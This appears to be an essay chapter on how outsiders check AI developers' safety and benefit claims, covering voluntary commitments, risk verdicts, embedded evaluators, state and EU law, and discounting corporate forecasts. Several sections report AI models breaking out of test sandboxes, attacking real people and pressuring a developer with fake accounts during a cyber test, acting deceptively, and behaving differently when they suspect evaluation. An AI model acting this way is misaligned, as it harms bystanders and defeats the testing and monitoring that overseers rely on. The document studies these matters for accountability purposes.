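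Fixed costs burden small firms most. Lyft and a smaller rival, Juno, sued over New York's pay rule in 2019, arguing that it favoured Uber, whose size let it keep drivers busier. They lost, and Juno closed that November. Its owner blamed the city's regulations. The FTC allows for this problem by considering the cost of evidence when it decides how much a company needs. The Digital Services Act avoids it by applying its strictest duties only to the largest services, but a product can then spread widely before outsiders gain any right to its data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Commission took almost four years to add it to the list of those services.

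## AI developers' safety claims and who checks them

AI developers make two kinds of safety claim, which outsiders have to check differently. Anyone who can observe a company can check its promises about conduct, such as a promise to let outsiders test a model. Statements about risk, such as "this model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe", concern events that may never happen, and developers usually make these judgments themselves from evidence that few others can see.

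### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, publishing the models' limitations and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

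*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' own wording. The researchers searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its publications showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple lowest, meeting 4 (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero.

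A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise to protect model weights. The companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. For the 11 companies that scored zero, the promise on weights is **not yet testable**. As far as public evidence shows, the commitments as a whole were **partly met**.

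The 53% isn't a realised ratio either, because it weights minor and major indicators equally. It also doesn't account for what companies would have done without the commitments, so a company that had always tested its models scored a 1 for continuing to do so. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, stating what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

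Later scoring has focused on disclosure in general. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI 0 on explaining how it acquires training data, although the company had listed broad types of source, such as public information and material from users. This is a useful test of openness, but it doesn't show whether a company kept a safety promise.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

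Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as models become more dangerous. Because developers write these frameworks, they can weaken them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

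Both companies have a reasonable argument for the change. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the world may be no safer, and the most careful developer will have lost its influence. But the new promises are much harder to check, because they depend on each company's own opinion of its competitors. The change also makes the older promises look less reliable as forecasts. A reader who relied on Anthropic's framework in 2023 would have expected it to bind the company when it mattered most, under intense competition.

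### How a developer arrives at "low risk"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, follows a typical sequence. The company first describes a threat model, the specific ways an AI model could cause a catastrophe. It then gathers evidence about Claude Mythos Preview's training and about abilities that would help the model do harm unnoticed, such as keeping secrets or reasoning in ways people can't read. Finally, it assesses each route to catastrophe and gives an overall verdict.

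The reasoning for each route is roughly a multiplication:

risk = P(the model tries) × P(it is capable, if it tries) × P(nobody stops it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to corrupt its successor's training, a 1 in 10 chance of being able to, and a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the company's monitoring. The combined risk is 1 in 10,000. If the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, and the chance that it would try is really 1 in 2, the risk is 1 in 200.

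Anthropic states its risk verdicts in words, which makes them hard to compare or score. In April 2026, it described the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its earlier models. That June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 report, changing the stated risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the report. Because neither term had a number attached, a reader of the summary could hardly have noticed the error.

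Verdicts on catastrophic risk are **not yet testable** as forecasts, so outsiders have to judge the evidence and reasoning behind them. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even if the risk were 1% a year, 99 years in 100 would pass without one. An observer would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% a year (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and developers replace their models within months.

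### The British test that changed a verdict

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

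Ordinary customers get Mythos 5 with safeguards and seldom ask it to break into a network, so the 21% isn't an estimate of how it behaves for them. The incident did not come close to a catastrophe, but it was evidence, and the company had not given it enough weight in its own assessment. Anthropic later raised its verdict on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

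Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out why the model had attacked real people. They rebuilt the test as a simulation and examined the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

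Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum. The models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. The reason matters for the next verdict because better training should carry over to real use, while good behaviour under observation might not.

### When the model suspects a test

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. It had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, compared with other recent Claude models, its output more often included suspicions that it was being tested.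 Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release model tested by AISI considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such suspicion could make a developer's safety results misleading. In an extreme example, a model behaves perfectly in the 960 of 1,000 test runs in which it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 10 of the other 40. The developer measures a misbehavior rate of 10 in 1,000, or 1%, although the model misbehaves 25% of the time when it suspects nothing.

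Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had affected a choice, not only that the model had considered the possibility of a test. It found strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent model. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic barely estimated in which direction, or by how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

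That objection is strong because suspicion can change a model's behaviour in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, but Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had concluded that they were simulated. A reader therefore can't correct Anthropic's 3.1% simply by raising it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. The July incident supports this recommendation, since the model held that belief while it was connected to the internet.

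Monitoring, the third term in the multiplication, is also becoming less certain. Companies typically have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them. UK AISI found that several properties that make this possible are weakening. If a developer relies more on monitoring because it trusts its tests less, the monitoring may be getting worse too.

### A verdict against the company's interest

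Developers' own tests can still reveal problems with their models. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

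Shelving a finished model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do it is better evidence that the company takes its tests seriously than any statement of principle. The decision shows that a model can fail the tests, but not that every model that should fail does, and outsiders don't know how narrowly other models passed. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and the public can't see whether the company corrected the underlying problem or only the behaviour that the tests detect. The outside assessors it has since invited in may be able to find out.

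### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR, the nonprofit that ran the coding trials, has been reviewing Anthropic's conclusions about risk since 2025. When METR reviewed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted draft and answered requests for further evidence. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. This probably improved the report, but it also means that the reviewer had already helped to correct the conclusions the public sees.

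In May 2026 METR published a more critical review (METR, 2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and that people are bad at answering such questions accurately, as METR's own coding trials had suggested. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating all of it.

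METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. Its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields since its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Judging a developer by whether its verdicts turn out to be right is therefore risky, because a company can reach a correct verdict with a poor argument and then use the same argument for a more capable model.

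Outside review can also reveal a difference between what a company tells the public and what it believes. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out its doubt, which would have made it more reassuring than the private text to a reader worried about AI speeding up its own development.

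Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

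SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This resembles the advertising rules for other products but is weaker, because it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic would presumably not have been penalized for its verdict on Opus 4.6, since METR found fault with the evidence but agreed with the conclusion. The law also doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, only to disclose how far they did.

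Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The European Union's rules go further on outside testing. The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks. They must normally also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The full reports go to the AI Office rather than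 the public, so this helps regulators much more than ordinary readers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the Californian law and the European code. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine a model mainly when it was nearly ready for release, though OpenAI has given some of them early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing is too late and too narrow. A model may do harm while employees use it internally, months before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and nobody can test those procedures by sending the model questions.

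In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic acted first, and in October six METR employees began working there with company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings but can't veto publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

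OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors in November. The terms vary considerably.

| Assessor | What it can examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with "employee-like" access for six people | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm anything learned only from talking to staff |
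| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards success | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

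*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot doesn't fulfil the pledge Sam Altman made on September 12. He thought OpenAI had plausibly kept the weaker promise it made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent outside evaluators.

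Going by the published terms, Anthropic's promise was **met** and Altman's has so far been **partly met**. Altman could still keep his in full. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

Redaction matters less if readers can tell where it happened. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. These terms prevent OpenAI from quietly hiding a bad result by claiming secrecy, because Transluce can at least tell the public that something important is missing. Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models, which is a more serious restriction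 because Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that harm can begin before release.

Apollo's assessment also has the advantage of being much easier to check than a verdict of "low risk". It divides the broad question of whether a model is safe into four narrower claims: that training didn't reward the model for undermining its developers' controls, that demanding tests don't lead it to do so, that it hasn't tried to during internal use, and that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. The third claim is about past events, so OpenAI's records could contradict it.

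The assessors are only partly independent. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, although the companies supply access and computing power. A bigger concern than money is that a developer can decline to renew an arrangement that embarrasses it. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot with four companies, participants also approved which of their non-public information could appear (METR gave each a private report first). Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz compared its role to contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

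Assessors don't need a developer's permission to test models whose weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. Anyone who doubts the results can download the models and repeat the tests, which isn't possible with Anthropic's or OpenAI's unreleased models. But public weights don't reveal how a developer trained a model or how its staff use it.

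### Who measures the effects on society

Developers give far more attention to catastrophic risk than to everyday effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developer reports issued at model release with 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely by outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and content moderation.

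Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. They can test a released model for bias by asking it questions, but they can't find out how much energy its training used or what its data workers earned. Developers said in interviews that they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

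The comparison leaves out most of the safety work described above, because Reuel and colleagues didn't count joint evaluations with groups such as METR and AISI. It therefore doesn't show that developers neglect safety in general, but it does suggest that they publish most where outsiders press them, and that voluntary reporting can shrink when the pressure eases.

Nearly all of these checks concern harm. The seven subjects are harms, costs or flaws, and the study excluded effects such as inequality and changes to people's work. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer could exaggerate what its model will do for cancer patients without breaching that part of the law. The RAISE Act and the European code don't require evidence for claims of social benefit either. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI examine models' behaviour and the companies' safeguards.

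The White House commitments of 2023 are a partial exception. In the eighth commitment, companies promised to support AI that helps meet "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. But the indicator that Wang and colleagues took from it measures whether a company supports such research, so a company could score full marks even if no patients benefited.

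This imbalance affects decisions about regulation, because legislators weigh the risks of AI against its promised benefits. If Anthropic tells them that a model is low-risk and that AI could cure most diseases within ten years, METR can examine records behind the first statement, but nobody has a comparable role for the second. A developer that already lets outsiders read its internal safety tests could also let health economists study what happens in the hospitals that use its models, with patients' privacy protected.

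## Comparing the cases and setting a discount

Until someone checks AI developers' claims of social benefit, the best guide to them is the record of earlier companies' claims. The table lists fifteen of these earlier claims, first eight forecasts, then seven statements about products already in use. Realised ratios are in brackets.

| Claim | When | Who made it or paid for it | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
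|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records could save America $81 billion a year | 2005, while spreading | Cerner, General Electric and others, through RAND | The average hospital saved nothing measurable | Not met (0) |
| Driverless cars for the public by 2017; a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | 2012 and 2019, before launch | Google; Tesla | Waymo opened to the public in 2020; Tesla had no robotaxis that year | Not met |
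| Wider internet access would lift 160 million people out of extreme poverty | 2014, while spreading | Facebook, through Deloitte | Africa still lacks the access assumed | Not yet testable |
| Boston could have no traffic in five years | 2015, while spreading | Uber | Ride-hailing increased delay in San Francisco | Reversed (−0.3) |
| Car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025 | 2016, while spreading | Lyft | No clear fall | Not met (0) |
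| California's drivers would earn well above the minimum wage | 2020, before new pay rules | Lyft and the app companies' campaign | Passenger drivers netted about the minimum wage at best | Not met (0.3 to 0.6) |
| Amazon would halve its injury rate by 2025 | 2021, in existing warehouses | Amazon | By Amazon's figures, a fall of roughly 21 to 43%, depending on the baseline | Partly met (0.4 to 0.9) |
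| AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030 | 2023, while spreading | Google, through BCG | The date lies ahead | Not yet testable |
| The median New York driver earned over $90,000 | 2014–15, in use | Uber | $61,000 | Partly met (0.7) |
| Free Basics brought people online | 2015, in use | Facebook | About 12% of people who had used free-data plans first came online through one | Partly met |
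| Autopilot's steering cut crashes by 40% | 2017, in use | Tesla, citing NHTSA | The calculation left out millions of miles | Not yet testable |
| Robots make warehouse jobs safer | 2019, in use | Amazon | Fewer lost-time injuries, more injuries in total | Met on the first, reversed on the second |
| Copilot makes programmers 55% faster | 2022, three months after release | GitHub | About 21% less time per task at three companies | Partly met (0.2 to 0.4) |
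| Waymo's cars have 79% fewer injury crashes | 2025, in use | Waymo | 81% fewer | Met (1.0) |
| Uber reduces drunk driving | Undated, in use | Uber | 6.1% fewer alcohol-related deaths | Met |

Six of the forecasts have come due, and only Amazon's promise about its own injury rate was even partly met. Researchers were able to test six of the seven statements about existing products, and all six were at least partly true, although the one about robots was true only on one measure. Microsoft helped to measure the Copilot result, so that evidence isn't independent. A company has data on a product already in use, but a forecaster has to guess how millions of people will use something most of them haven't tried.

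### What the accurate claims had in common

A claim should be more reliable if the outcome is narrow and countable, outsiders can get the data, the company controls the result, and little depends on how people respond. Waymo's injury claim nearly meets all four conditions, while Uber's traffic forecast met none.

The other cases fit less well. Lyft's forecast about car ownership failed completely, even though it was measurable and the Census Bureau publishes the data. Open data make a false claim easier to expose, but that is a weak deterrent when the predicted date is nine years away. Control over the result didn't guarantee a reliable claim either, since the app companies set their drivers' pay and Google and Tesla built their own cars. Uber's claim about drunk driving, which named no amount, held up even though it depended entirely on what people did after leaving a bar.

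How far each claim went beyond what the company had measured distinguishes the cases better. Waymo claimed a crash rate for the kind of streets where its cars had already driven. GitHub timed one exercise and advertised a general gain, RAND scaled up results from single hospitals to a whole country, and BCG extrapolated from its own clients to global emissions. But a company can also misreport what it has measured, as Uber did when it overstated New York drivers' income by almost half despite having every payment on record.

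Anyone who looks at fifteen claims for long enough will find some pattern in them, so larger records are a useful check.

### Forecasts for railways and roads

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecast and actual traffic in the opening year of 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Rail lines carried on average 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, a realised ratio of 0.49. That average excludes two German lines that far exceeded their forecasts, and including them raises the ratio to about 0.6. Roads carried 9.5% more traffic than forecast, a ratio of about 1.1.

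About nine in ten rail forecasts were too high. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but they were too low about as often as they were too high. Both kinds of forecast depend on how people choose to travel, which makes them imprecise but can't explain why only the rail forecasts were consistently too high. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that promoters of rail lines have learned that high forecasts get lines approved. Their data can't prove a motive, but honest uncertainty would rarely produce errors so heavily in one direction. The rail forecasts also got no better in 30 years, although forecasters often said that their techniques had improved.

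A planner can use such a record through reference class forecasting. They first choose a set of similar finished projects, then measure how far the results differed from the forecasts and how widely those errors varied. They correct the new forecast by the typical error, and only then adjust it for anything unusual about the new project.

Suppose a city expects 100,000 passengers a day on a new railway. Past rail forecasts, excluding those for the German lines, suggest that about 48,600 would actually ride. The errors in those forecasts had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, so if they follow a bell curve, about two in three such lines would carry between 20,500 and 76,700. The choice of reference class is crucial, because if the city applied the rail correction to a forecast of 100,000 vehicles on a road, it would plan for 48,600 when past road forecasts suggest about 109,500.

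The correction also depends on how much risk the planner will accept. For rail projects, Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives a 40% increase to the cost estimate for planners who accept an even chance of going over budget, and a 57% increase for those who accept only a one-in-five chance.

The British Treasury requires a similar correction for what it calls optimism bias. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* sets upper adjustments to capital costs that range from 24% for standard buildings to 200% for equipment and development projects. These figures reflect the average error in past projects at an early stage of planning.

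Officials can reduce the adjustment as they learn more. In an invented case from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), they add 66% to the cost of a £100 million engineering project, making £166 million. They then spend £10 million to eliminate a risk that could have cost £30 million. This reduces the adjustment to £36 million and the total, including the £10 million, to £146 million. A technology company could earn a smaller discount in the same way. GitHub, for example, could have repeated its trial with professional programmers working on their own code before it advertised a general gain.

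No such table exists for benefits. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells officials to adjust benefit estimates too, but its generic percentages cover only cost and time.

### What sponsorship does to a study

Companies made or paid for every claim in the table of cases, so the table can't show how much sponsorship matters. Medicine has much better evidence, because thousands of drug trials have corporate funding and thousands don't. In 2012 Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, combined 48 studies comparing the two groups. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely to find a positive outcome, with a margin of error from 1.21 to 1.44. If 60% of independent trials favoured a drug, about 79% of industry-funded ones would. *Epistemic Corruption, the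 Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that Cochrane's 2017 update, which covered 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials, reached similar results.

The industry-funded research did no worse on standard measures of the risk of bias, so a reader can't find the problem by checking whether a trial was properly randomised. One possible explanation is that the conclusions went further than the data. Another is that companies choose to test drugs that are more likely to work, in which case some of the extra positive results are correct.

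The degree of control seems to matter even within industry-funded research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Six of eleven studies of surgical research found no association between funding and results. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of trials of additives in infant formula, also found none. Only 11 of its 67 trials had declared non-industry funding. Of those, 7 (64%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%). The ratio of the two rates is 1.26, close to Cochrane's figure, so the review may have been too small to detect the difference.

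The drug studies are a good reason to distrust a sponsored result somewhat more than an independent one. But they count how often results favour the sponsor, not how much those results exaggerate, so we can't use them to work out how much to discount a figure such as RAND's $81 billion.

### Why one average discount misleads

Eight of the fifteen claims have a realised ratio. The midpoints of their ranges average about 0.35, so a reader might expect 35% of the benefit a company promises.

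Applied to Uber's traffic forecast, that rule would have predicted that ride-hailing would cut daily delay in San Francisco by about 27,800 hours, but ride-hailing increased it by 25,900 hours. Applied to Waymo, the rule would have predicted 28% fewer injury crashes, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer.

Splitting the claims into forecasts and statements about existing products helps a little. The five forecasts with a ratio average 0.16, and the three statements average 0.67. But both groups are very small, and the forecast average still combines a claim that got the direction of the effect wrong with others that got it right but exaggerated the size.

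### Direction first, then size

A better method is to ask how likely the product is to do any good on the measure in question, and then how large the benefit would be if it did. The expected benefit is:

claimed benefit × [P(benefit) × ratio if there is a benefit + P(harm) × ratio if there is harm]

The second ratio is negative. Any remaining probability covers the case where the product makes no difference.

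Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, helps with the direction. Suppose a reader starts out 30% confident that a product reduces injuries, and its maker then announces that it does. The reader thinks the company would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 = 39%

The announcement adds only nine points, because the company would probably have made it anyway. Now suppose that the reader, starting again from 30%, learns instead that the claim has passed an outside check. True claims pass this check 90% of the time and false ones only 10%:

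(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 = 79%

If the announcement and the check are independent, a reader who counts both as evidence can be 85% confident in the claim. If a claim fails the check, confidence in it would drop from 30% to under 5%.

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate what to look for. A statement is strong evidence when the company would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Figures in formal documents are therefore stronger evidence than remarks on stage, since a false statement in a share prospectus can bring a lawsuit. Admissions also tend to be stronger evidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI. Most companies have little reason to say that about their own product, although a warning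 that a model is dangerously capable can also work as advertising.

The best guide to the size of the discount is the record of past claims that went about as far beyond their evidence. The multiplier applied to a claimed benefit should start near 1 if the product was measured in the conditions where people will use it, and far lower if the claim is a national or global total extrapolated from a few examples.

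### A cure for most diseases

Dario Amodei forecast that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in under a decade. To apply a discount to this forecast, we first need to express it as a number. Suppose it means 90% less death and disability from these diseases by 2036 than there would have been without AI.

The forecast is probably right that AI will help against cancer and Alzheimer's. Medical experts who reject the forecast still expect AI to help, and the Swedish screening trial found more breast cancers with AI and no more false alarms. A 90% chance of some measurable reduction in these diseases seems reasonable, with little risk that AI would make them worse overall.

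The claimed size of the benefit deserves a much heavier discount. Nobody has measured an effect anywhere near this large, and most of the work of turning a new drug into better public health happens in hospitals and regulators' offices, which Anthropic doesn't control. Amodei acknowledged this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, when he suggested that producing and distributing AI's cures could take five years or thirty, depending on regulatory policy.

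If there is a benefit and the realised ratio is 0.2, the expected reduction is 0.9 × 0.2 × 90%, or about 16%. A ratio of 0.05 would give 4%, and 0.5 would give about 40%. The choice of ratio is a judgement, and it affects the result far more than the direction does. A 16% reduction would still be an enormous benefit, but a health minister who expected 90% might cancel cancer wards that patients will need in 2036.

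### A safer model

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If these results are read as a claim about how the models behave when they don't suspect a test, they imply a 92% reduction.

Mythos 5.2 is probably safer than Mythos 5, because the difference between their test results is so large. The size of the improvement is doubtful, since the newer model may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. If that explains half of the fall in rule-breaking, Mythos 5.2 would break the rules about 21% of the time in similar situations that it believed were real. It would still be safer than Mythos 5, but it would break the rules about seven times as often as it did in the tests.

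Anthropic's overall verdict of "low" risk needs different arithmetic, because discounting a safety claim makes the estimated risk larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's argument puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700

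The reader's estimate is six times the developer's, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If outside assessors reduced that chance from 5% to 1%, the estimate would fall to about 1 in 5,000. For small risks, checking the argument can therefore matter more than refining the developer's number.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

The poor record of benefit forecasts is no reason to expect AI to improve slowly. In 2026, AI solved famous open problems in mathematics sooner than many people had expected. Uber's mistaken forecast about traffic would have been a bad reason to discount predictions of such results, because a proof can be correct without anyone changing their habits.

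Outsiders have closely followed a forecast about capability that Amodei made in March 2025. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code he meant, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, charitably took him to mean code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months after the forecast, concludes that the answer was probably no. A few teams had reached 90%, but the company-wide share of merged code, meaning code accepted into the shared codebase, was nearer 50%.

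Later figures come from Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* and its share filing. A Chinese news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reports the filing's figures.

| Date | Months after the forecast | AI's share of Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | – | Low single digits |
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% of merged code, by Redwood's estimate |
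| May 2026 | 14 | More than 80% of merged code |
| September 2026 | 18 | More than 90% of contributions |

The forecast was **not met** by its date, even on the charitable reading. The company passed 90% roughly 14 to 18 months after the forecast, two to three times Amodei's outer limit of six months. Redwood read his words as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.65² = 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

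Nobody has an adequate count for the industry as a whole. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found in 2025 that the predicted transformation had not happened. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that the 90% figure might well be right by then, although the blogger had expected to laugh at the forecast. The post offered no measurement.

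Redwood was more troubled by what Amodei said afterwards. In October 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer pressed him, he said it held "on many teams". Redwood concluded that his offhand remarks deserve little trust but that precise statements in Anthropic's formal reports deserve more.

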